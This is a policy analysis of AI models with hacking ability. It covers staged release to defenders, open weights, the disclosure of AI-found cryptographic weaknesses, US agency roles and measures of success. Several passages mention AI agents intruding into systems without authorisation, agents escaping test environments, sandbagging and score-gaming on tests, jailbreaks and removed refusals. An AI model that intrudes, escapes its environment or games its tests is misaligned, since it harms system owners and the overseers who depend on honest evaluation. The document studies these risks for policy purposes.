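Early access gives the software maker a useful one-month head start. A company that runs the software on its own servers could install the patch on 26 October and be safe before the public release. But half the customers would still be vulnerable seven weeks after that release. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the defect was, so repairing more vulnerabilities puts customers who are slow to install patches at some extra risk. Those customers need help with installation as much as the software maker needs early access.

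The public release is also an imperfect deadline for defenders, because attackers can't freely use the model's hacking ability until someone finds a serious jailbreak, steals the weights or releases a comparable model without safeguards. UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind suggests that defenders may often have more than 30 days, although a jailbreak could appear within a week. Keeping the safeguards strong for several months would probably help a hospital more than extending the partners' stage from 30 days to 45.

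### The evidence that staged release reduced harm

There is good evidence that partners used early access to find and repair vulnerabilities, including hundreds that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. This probably prevented some attacks, but no independent study appears to have measured whether staged release reduced the number of attacks or the damage they did.

VulnCheck's low count of attacks on the vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic could mean that early repair worked, that the vulnerabilities were never very useful to attackers, or that nobody has noticed the attacks yet. CISA's reports of attacks with AI agents are also inconclusive, because they don't show whether the attackers used a restricted model, a public one or an open-weight one.

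The June suspension is no better as a test. It took Fable 5 away from both hackers and defenders, and Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to look for vulnerabilities. Nobody has published how many attacks the 19-day suspension prevented or how many repairs it delayed.

A useful study would compare similar products whose makers did and didn't have early access, counting the vulnerabilities attackers exploited before a patch was available and in the three months after. It would have to account for partners being mostly large companies with good security teams, which would patch faster anyway. When there are too many equally qualified applicants to admit at once, admitting them in random order would make the comparison much fairer and leave less room for favouritism.

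## Security and the openness of research

Early access to a model helps defenders only while attackers lack anything comparable. How long that lasts depends partly on several separate decisions about openness, which people tend to treat as one. A developer decides whether to publish a model's weights, whoever finds a weakness decides whether to publish it, and a government decides how much outsiders may see of its tests. The answers can differ, as they did in November 2026, when Anthropic published new mathematics that its models had produced but did not release the models.

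### Releasing the weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can study it without asking its developer, and some ways of detecting sandbagging require training the model further or examining its internals. A hospital can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, so patient records stay on site and nobody else can switch the model off. When Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, a security team with a downloaded model could have kept working.

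Small companies can build on an open-weight model without depending on a supplier that may also be a rival. The AI Action Plan backed open-weight models partly for this reason, but left developers to decide whether to release them. The White House also expected some open models to become global standards and wanted those to be American.

The argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer permanently loses control of the model. After the Amazon jailbreak, Anthropic could strengthen Fable 5's safeguards for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but criminals will keep the old one. They can also remove its refusals, and nobody monitors what they ask it.

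The harm a release adds depends on what attackers can already download. A model weaker than the best open one adds little, while the first open model that can reliably take over a company's network would add a lot. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring them instead. No model finished UK AISI's simulated network attack until almost two years later, so the agency's conclusion should be reconsidered.

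Developers can test how dangerous an open-weight model could become before they release it. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it trained a copy of the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the copy still fell short of the company's "high" risk level. Developers can't undo such a release, and other people will keep improving the model afterwards, so the model needs to pass a test like this by a wide margin first.

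### How long a closed model stays ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models are about four months behind closed ones. UK AISI put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Results from The Last Ones, a 32-step test, allow a rough check. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in July 2026, about the same as the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged in earlier tests. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, which suggests a lag of five to six months if test conditions were similar.

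Suppose a developer notices on 1 January that an unreleased model has a dangerous ability, and gives the model to trusted partners on 1 March. If the gap between closed and open-weight models is counted from March, a comparable open-weight model will appear between 1 July and 1 October. By then the partners will have had the model for four to seven months, which is long enough to repair a lot of software but far too short to replace the encryption the internet runs on. Other defenders will have had it for less time or not at all.

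The Five Eyes agencies were similarly pessimistic in June. According to CyberScoop, they expected hacking abilities like Fable 5's to become widely available within the year despite the companies' efforts to restrict them.

Epoch's figure measures general ability, but a model can be close behind in programming and far behind in mathematics. The figure also compares only models that people can use, so open models are probably further behind what developers have in their laboratories. The weights are free, but running a very large model for 100 million tokens costs money, which will hold back a small criminal group more than a government.

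The gap also depends on how easily other companies can copy the leading models. In September the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA warned that China-based companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stopping this distillation might widen the gap, but the theft of a model could quickly close it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at about level three of five on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, according to Newsbomb's *OpenAI και Anthropic εντόπισαν αδυναμίες στην κρυπτογράφηση του Διαδικτύου μέσω της ΑΙ* (2026). At that level, a company can resist ordinary attacks but remains vulnerable to sophisticated state espionage.

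### The old argument about disclosure

In the 1990s, researchers who reported software vulnerabilities often heard nothing back. Some began publishing full details on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which pushed companies to write patches but also gave attackers instructions. Coordinated disclosure was a compromise in which researchers report a vulnerability privately and set a deadline for publishing it. Some AI companies favour privacy more strongly. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company usually publishes a vulnerability only with the software maker's consent.

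Cryptographers have an extra reason to publish. They usually can't prove that a system is secure, so their confidence comes from years of failed attempts to break it. They also need other people to check claimed attacks. In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, the basis of several new encryption standards. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024) recounts how reviewers quickly found a fatal flaw in the attack. If the researcher had told only a government, officials might have abandoned sound standards because of a mistake.

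US policy has favoured publication since 1985, when President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires the government to control such results, it has to classify them. Agencies can't restrict unclassified fundamental research or its publication unless a statute lets them.

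The directive protects a professor with a federal grant but has little effect on an AI company, because it excludes proprietary research and doesn't oblige anyone to publish. The government would also struggle to classify a company's discovery if the company objected, because President Barack Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. If a company and a university found the same weakness, the university could publish it the next day even if the company chose to keep it secret for years.

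Researchers can still consult a government voluntarily. MATZOV, the Israeli military's encryption centre, spent months discussing with NIST an attack on several candidate standards before publishing it in 2022. MATZOV estimated that the attack put three of them, including Kyber and Dilithium, below the required level of security. NIST standardised versions of Kyber and Dilithium in 2024, after other cryptographers had two years to examine the attack.

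### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a website prove its identity. It depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve quickly. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind today's most common systems, so NIST has standardised post-quantum replacements that should resist one. Two of these, ML-KEM for agreeing keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

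In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack that Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme under review at NIST, and announced it on NIST's public forum the same day. The model took about 60 hours, with some human guidance. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reduced the estimated work of recovering a key for the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million, while the larger versions remained impractical to attack. Immediate publication was easy to justify because HAWK was only a candidate. Its designers later withdrew it.

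Anthropic took longer over its next result, which concerned the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It shared its findings with several cryptographers on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says*, and published four papers on 30 November. The US government also received drafts before publication. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm that beats known methods on some lattice problems, but only for keys much larger than anyone uses.

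An attack can be faster in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the best existing method takes 2ⁿ steps for a key of size n, and a new one takes 2 to the power (log₂ n)³.

| Key size n | Existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ steps | 2⁵¹² steps |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ steps | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ steps | 2¹⁷²⁸ steps |

If real keys have size 256, the new method is far worse than the old one, and neither is close to feasible. The discovery is still a warning, because someone may improve the formula. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which have extra regularities that make encryption faster. The other three papers raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

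The two weeks of private review went badly. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers newly organised to advise on such discoveries, put up a website before its statement was ready. An Anthropic engineer's link to the site had 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who knew the secret, posted a hash of the main paper's title. Others worked out the title within a day, according to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. A hash protects a short title poorly because anyone can hash guesses until one matches.

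*A complete nothingburger* (The Block, 2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself and later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". In *How to Respond Not if but When*, Knodel (2026) put more of the blame on commentators who wouldn't wait. But Anthropic could have announced in mid-November, without helping an attacker, that it had a theoretical result, that real keys were safe and that the papers would follow in two weeks.

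On 2 December the NSA warned that unspecified findings by AI companies, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The companies did not publish these findings. A US official said they were different from Anthropic's published results, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

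| Discovery | What the companies made public | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK, July | The attack and the new security estimates | Nothing they are known to have acknowledged |
| Lattices, 30 November | Four papers, with proofs | The models |
| Internet cryptography, 2 to 5 December | That weaknesses exist and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | The affected algorithms, the methods and the exact dates |

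The post-quantum standards replace older public-key systems, so the weaknesses are probably in one or more of those older systems. Google and Microsoft added to the speculation by announcing that from 15 March 2027 their browsers would show a full-screen warning for websites whose certificates depend on an authority that uses P-256, a common signature method (Exame, *OpenAI e Anthropic confirmam descoberta de falhas na criptografia da internet*, 2026). Neither company has identified P-256 as the subject of the secret findings.

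### What the official statements advised

The NSA advised people who run, own or supply national security systems to list every place they use cryptography, give priority to the agency's approved post-quantum algorithms, and require those algorithms in new purchases. It singled out the signatures that devices use to check their built-in software, because these may be impossible to change after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It also told operators to isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately.

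In a calmer joint statement that day, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA found no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography, but expected criminals and foreign adversaries to gain similar AI abilities, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). They gave no technical requirements or timetable. Eight technology companies then urged all organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards as soon as possible. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than intended.

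Reuters could not reconcile "significant" with "no immediate and widespread threat", as The Standard's *Do not ignore this* reported. The two are compatible if the danger is mainly to secrets that have to last. Spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and z is the number of years before an attacker can break the current encryption. If the inequality holds, some data will be exposed while it should still be secret. Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and the change takes five. If an attack is 30 years away, the records are safe. If AI brings the attack forward to 15 years away, even a record the hospital sends today is at risk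 if someone copies it. Changing the encryption protects only records sent after the change.

According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum key agreement in their most important systems, until the end of 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures in those systems, and until 2035 to migrate most other systems. A closed model typically stays ahead of open ones for only a few months, which is much less time than agencies have to meet these deadlines.

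### Whether the secrecy was justified

Ordinary coordinated disclosure doesn't work well for this mathematical weakness, because no single company can repair it and almost everyone would still be exposed when a 90-day deadline passed. Attackers could use the method as soon as it was published, so OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to withhold it.

Officials have a weaker case for leaving organisations to guess which cryptographic function to replace first. A bank with a small security team may have to choose whether to start with its key agreement or its signatures. The government's deadlines put key agreement first, but the browser warnings concern signatures. Officials could tell the bank which is more urgent without naming an algorithm, though even that would give attackers a clue about where to look.

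Other laboratories may find the weaknesses anyway. Two companies reached their findings separately, which suggests that others with similar models could succeed too, although the two haven't disclosed whether their findings were the same. Knowing that a weakness exists also makes searching for it more attractive. Thieves might also steal the findings, a risk that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raised. The two companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their best models.

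The NSA now knows of weaknesses in systems that other countries use too, and part of its job is to break codes. In their statement, the companies mentioned reporting the weaknesses to the US government but to no one else. Foreign governments and independent cryptographers therefore have to trust Washington's assessment, and the companies gave no date for publishing the evidence.

### Secret tests

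A government's reasons for classifying its tests vary by task. A task built on an unknown vulnerability in real equipment is useful to an attacker, and one based on intelligence about foreign hackers might reveal how officials got that intelligence. A task set in a simulated company network is much less sensitive if it involves only familiar techniques.

Keeping test tasks secret also makes it harder for developers to train models for the test, whether they want a high score to advertise or a low one to avoid restrictions. Testers can detect inflated scores by writing two equally difficult sets of tasks, publishing only one, and comparing a model's scores on both. Suppose a model solves 18 of 20 public tasks and 12 of 20 secret ones. A gap at least that wide would appear by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is suspicious but not conclusive. If the model solved 90 of 100 public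 tasks and 60 of 100 secret ones, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Because UK AISI published the details of Zero Energy, readers know that a set-up error gave the models too much access. Anyone can also see that UK AISI and OpenAI ranked Astra and Sol in opposite orders on how well they stayed within limits, and ask why. A similar error in the NSA's classified benchmarks might go unnoticed for years.

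Officials sometimes withhold results for reasons unrelated to attackers. In October 2024, about 40 researchers tested several AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, and found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter said this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. NIST declined to comment. Some participants also reportedly found parts of NIST's own guidelines too vague to use. Publishing that finding could have helped other testers without any risk to security.

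### Between publishing and withholding

Governments and companies can choose something between full publication and silence.

| Approach | Model weights | Security findings | Government tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Publish test results but not the weights | Describe the danger and the remedy | Publish the conditions, number of runs and scores |
| Delayed publication | Release once comparable open models exist | Publish once most users have switched | Publish tasks that are too easy for new models |
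| Vetted access | Let researchers study the model on secure computers | Let independent experts check the attack | Let cleared outsiders repeat the test |

A summary is quick, but its readers have to trust whoever wrote it. Reuters could not tell from the December statements, which were summaries, how serious the threat was. Summaries work better for failed attacks. The review group asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. Chris Peikert, one of its members, made a similar request in an article on 20 November. If a strong model attacks a system for weeks without success, that is useful evidence for anyone choosing encryption and gives attackers little help.

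Delayed publication suits government tests particularly well because they go out of date quickly, as Zero Energy did. Once a test is saturated, testers lose little by publishing the harmless parts. Before each round of testing, the NSA could also publish a hash of its tasks, its threshold and a long random string. The string would prevent the kind of guessing that revealed Anthropic's title. When the NSA later declassified the tasks and threshold, outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed them.

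A fixed publication date for cryptographic findings is hard to defend when nobody knows how long it will take to replace the affected cryptography. It would be more practical to set a fixed date for reconsidering whether to publish, and to involve independent cryptographers in that review. Otherwise the companies and the government could put off publication indefinitely.

Vetted access allows real checking, and the review group's work on the lattice papers is a promising example. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping with attacks on widely used cryptography, and these will also obstruct the academics who test it. Peikert wants AI companies to give academic cryptographers their most capable models, which would require exceptions to the new safeguards.

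The exceptions would need careful terms. American export rules exempt fundamental research, which lets foreign students and staff take part, but a university can lose the exemption if its researchers accept limits on what they may publish. A company that offers access in return for permanent secrecy might therefore force a professor to exclude foreign members of the research team. A university can much more easily accept a short delay in publication so that the company can remove its trade secrets.

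## Dividing the work between agencies and judging the results

On 2 December 2026 the NSA issued a stark warning about cryptography in its own name, and a calmer one jointly with CISA and the national cyber director. A water utility that read both had no obvious office to ask which one to follow. A lead body is supposed to prevent this by settling disagreements between agencies and giving outsiders one office to contact.

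### Four kinds of lead body

A civilian security agency such as CISA already knows the people who run power stations and hospitals, and it can publish most of what it learns. But its staff know more about networks than about frontier models, and it can't order a private company to fix anything.

An intelligence agency such as the NSA employs skilled hackers and knows what foreign hackers are doing, so it can write realistic tests. But it often can't explain its decisions in public, and companies may hesitate to tell it about unpatched vulnerabilities that it could exploit. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reduces this problem because it has its own name and deals openly with companies, although it belongs to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Secret warnings from GCHQ reach the centre quickly, but the conflict of interest remains.

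Companies talk fairly freely to a standards institute such as NIST because it can't fine them, but it also can't make them hand over a model. A regulator can, once a law gives it that power, but companies that fear a fine will be more guarded and involve their lawyers from the start.

Splitting the work makes sense. The civilian agency could lead on sharing information, repair and response, while the standards institute runs the tests with intelligence officers on the team. A regulator would receive the compulsory reports. Each extra agency adds a handover that can delay a warning, so a small office close to the president or prime minister should have the authority to settle disputes within days.

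### Who does what in the United States

The June order directed the Treasury Secretary to form the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but the White House leads it, in partnership with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, according to CDO Magazine. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the administration to take the models' hacking abilities seriously, according to the legal publication Lawfare, and that may explain his department's role. The Treasury has much more contact with banks than with water utilities or the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

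The NSA decides which models count as covered frontier models. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA shared the job of setting up the classified testing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described CISA as "in tatters" and doubted that the agency could do its part.

CAISI's position in the Commerce Department could make developers wary of giving it models that have no safeguards, because the same department suspended Anthropic's models in June. The export control bureau is separate from NIST, which CAISI is part of, but a company might not rely on that separation.

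Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has chaired the Super Intelligence Force since October. Its vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, research and engineering at the Pentagon, and the government's personnel office. The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as a model. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

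In November Clayton took on a third job when Trump removed Sean Cairncross as national cyber director and nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* that Clayton is filling the post until the Senate confirms her. One person with three jobs can settle disputes between agencies quickly. But under the June order, the NSA's director has to consult the national cyber director about the threshold for covered models. That was already a weak check, and it is weaker for now because Clayton also heads the intelligence community, to which the NSA belongs.

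The White House plans to move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, and to integrate the national cyber director's office into the new structure. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The Justice Department has set up its own AI task force to coordinate prosecutions and deal with Clayton's task force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

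### The absence of CISA from the task force

CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the task force, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A month later, experts warned that without CISA the group could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November the task force discussed how to get those operators to report attacks, the subject of a rule CISA has been writing for years.

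The White House does not appear to have answered the criticism directly. Its closest response is *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a release that presents CISA, Gold Eagle and the task force as parts of one coordinated effort. CISA does help to run Gold Eagle, and the task force is supposed to coordinate with CISA's parent department, so the administration hasn't shut the agency out of AI security. But CISA has less influence over a plan it hears about through its parent department than over one it helps to write.

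### Staff, money and legal footing

CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025. Nick Andersen, now its acting director, insisted in September 2025 that it remained highly functional, according to SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says*. By June 2026, the homeland security secretary thought the agency probably needed around 600 more people and that hiring them could take a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

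According to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*, the White House announced on 25 November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more, but did not say how this would affect the agency's total staff. Six days earlier, senators had heard that CISA was nearly 1,000 people below its January 2025 level. If nobody else leaves, the agency will still be about 600 short after the next 400 arrive, or about 400 short if the 1,000 figure doesn't yet account for the first 200 hires.

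The administration's 2027 budget proposal, however, would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and eliminate about 867 posts, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) put the cuts at up to $707 million and 766 staff, perhaps because it used a different baseline. By either count, the government is recruiting 400 people while proposing to abolish roughly twice as many posts, though some of those may already be vacant.

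The administration argues that a smaller CISA would concentrate on defending federal networks and critical infrastructure. Senator Elissa Slotkin replied that the cuts would hit the programmes that warn states and utilities. She noted that in July CISA had found a threat to water systems and sent staff to brief the states. Michael LoSapio, Trump's nominee to run the agency, told her that more money doesn't necessarily mean more security. That's true of software purchases, but briefing water utilities requires staff.

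LoSapio would be CISA's first Senate-confirmed director in almost two years, according to *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses* (Matishak, 2026). One senator from each party planned to delay his confirmation, according to *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

CAISI is much smaller than CISA. In 2024 Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on setting up the institute, when CISA's budget was roughly $3 billion. The main expense of testing is people who can design the tests and read the transcripts, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. Computing time is a smaller expense, since a typical run on UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost $168.

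CAISI also has no statute of its own. The Commerce Department created it administratively in 2023, so a future secretary could close it as abruptly as the government closed CIPAC, the forum where companies and officials discussed security. A law could give it a budget line, faster hiring and firm protection for developers' secrets. One reason to wait is that a mission written in 2024 might have left out agents that break out of their test environments. Congress could address this by writing CAISI's existence and funding into law and letting its tasks change.

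### Designating AI as critical infrastructure

The United States recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed adding AI, with CISA as the lead agency. The new sector would cover frontier models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips, according to Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

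The group argues that because many sectors depend on the same few models, one attack could spread across several sectors. The 19-day loss of Fable 5 in June was a milder disruption of this kind, although a government order caused it. Data centres are also physical targets, and Iranian drones have hit some of Amazon's. Designation would give AI companies priority for federal help, including threat intelligence and incident response, often for free. The group prefers CISA because it already manages eight sectors and handles problems that cross between them.

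Offering free help to some of the world's richest companies is odd when CISA struggles to reach rural water utilities. Designation alone also wouldn't require a developer to report an escaped agent or submit a model for testing. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects frontier models to be covered eventually, possibly within an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicts a fight over who leads. Adding frontier models to the information technology sector would be quicker than creating a new one and would probably bring most of the benefits, since CISA already leads that sector.

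### How other governments organise the work

The figures below date from 2022 to 2025, and some of these bodies have probably grown since.

| | Main bodies | Budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | UK AISI, in the science and technology department, tests models; the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, advises on defence and incidents | About £66 million a year for UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff at UK AISI |
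| European Union | The AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models; the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports national authorities | About €46.5 million to start the AI Office | More than 125 at the AI Office |
| China | The Cyberspace Administration regulates AI services; a network of universities and laboratories, the China AI Safety and Development Association, represents the country abroad | No comparable public figure | No comparable public figure |
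| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University hosts the AI safety institute; the Cyber Security Agency handles national cybersecurity | S$50 million for the research centre, announced in 2022 | No comparable public figure |

Britain spends several times as much on its testing institute as Congress first allocated to the American one, which helps to explain why most of the public evidence on AI models' hacking ability is British. The EU put its testers and enforcers in the same office, which avoids a handover but gives developers a reason to be guarded with the testers. Singapore's approach of basing testing at a university suits a small country, because the university can hire researchers from abroad and share them with other projects. However, a university would be a poor place to keep classified tests.

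### Measuring whether a strategy works

Agencies tend to report activity, such as meetings held or indicators shared. The five measures below are closer to what a strategy is for.

| Measure | Definition | Data source | Computable from public data in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to patch | Median days from confirming a vulnerability to releasing a version that fixes it, with unrepaired cases included | Gold Eagle's case records; finders' and maintainers' logs | No |
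| Share of reports acted on | Of valid reports at least 90 days old, the share that led to a fix, a workaround or a reasoned refusal | The same, plus developers' records of model flaws | Partly, for one company |
| Time from incident to notice | Days from an agent's first unauthorised entry to a warning that reaches the victim | Developers' logs and victims' records | Only for incidents that became public |
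| Share of frontier releases tested beforehand | Releases that government testers had for at least two weeks before any outside customer, divided by all releases above a public threshold | CAISI, the NSA and developers | No |
| Test findings that changed a release | Government tests after which the developer changed the safeguards, access or date, divided by all completed tests | Testers' recommendations and developers' written replies | A few examples, but no rate |

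The first measure must include unrepaired vulnerabilities. Suppose maintainers fix three of ten vulnerabilities, after 5, 10 and 15 days, and the other seven are still open after 100. The median repair time for the three is 10 days, but the median for all ten is more than 100. Anthropic's dashboard has the same problem. Maintainers had patched only 12 percent of the reported vulnerabilities by 2 November, so nobody can yet calculate a median for the whole group.

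That 12 percent is also the best public figure for the second measure, but it's rough. It includes reports too recent to expect a fix for and leaves out those that maintainers rejected for good reasons.

Patching quickly can also cause harm. Patches for vulnerabilities that AI had found caused a string of outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Clayton told Congress instead that unrelated technical problems and system upgrades caused the outages. Whichever account is right, an agency that has to fix some vulnerabilities within three days has less time to test the fixes. Officials should therefore publish the share of patches that had to be withdrawn alongside the time taken to patch.

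On the third measure, the delay in the Medicare portal case was 84 days, from 18 June to 10 September. OpenAI had documented the intrusion for at least 29 of those days. Hugging Face detected its intruder itself, so the useful interval in that case is the ten days until OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. Two cases can't establish a trend, and the longest delays are missing from the data because nobody has discovered those incidents yet.

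Calculating the fourth measure requires a public list of the models that the government tested before release. Without one, outsiders can only calculate a minimum. If developers released ten frontier models in a year and confirmed that the government had tested four of them, the true share could be anything from 40 to 100 percent. The government could publish the true share without revealing any test questions.

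The fifth is the hardest to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI credited CAISI and UK AISI with finding weaknesses that it then fixed, but some of the testing was on a product already on sale. The best-known restrictions of 2026 don't clearly count either. Amazon's researchers, not government testers, found the Fable 5 jailbreak, and OpenAI presented Astra's limits as its own decision. A low rate might mean that the tests are useless or that developers fix the problems before officials arrive. Distinguishing the two would require testers to put their recommendations in writing before the release and developers to answer each one.

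An agency shouldn't be the only judge of its own figures. The Government Accountability Office could check them each year, including the classified ones, and publish the totals. Gold Eagle could start sooner by publishing monthly counts of the reports it has received and how many of those have a fix. Grouping the reports by month of arrival would let anyone see whether fixes were getting faster.
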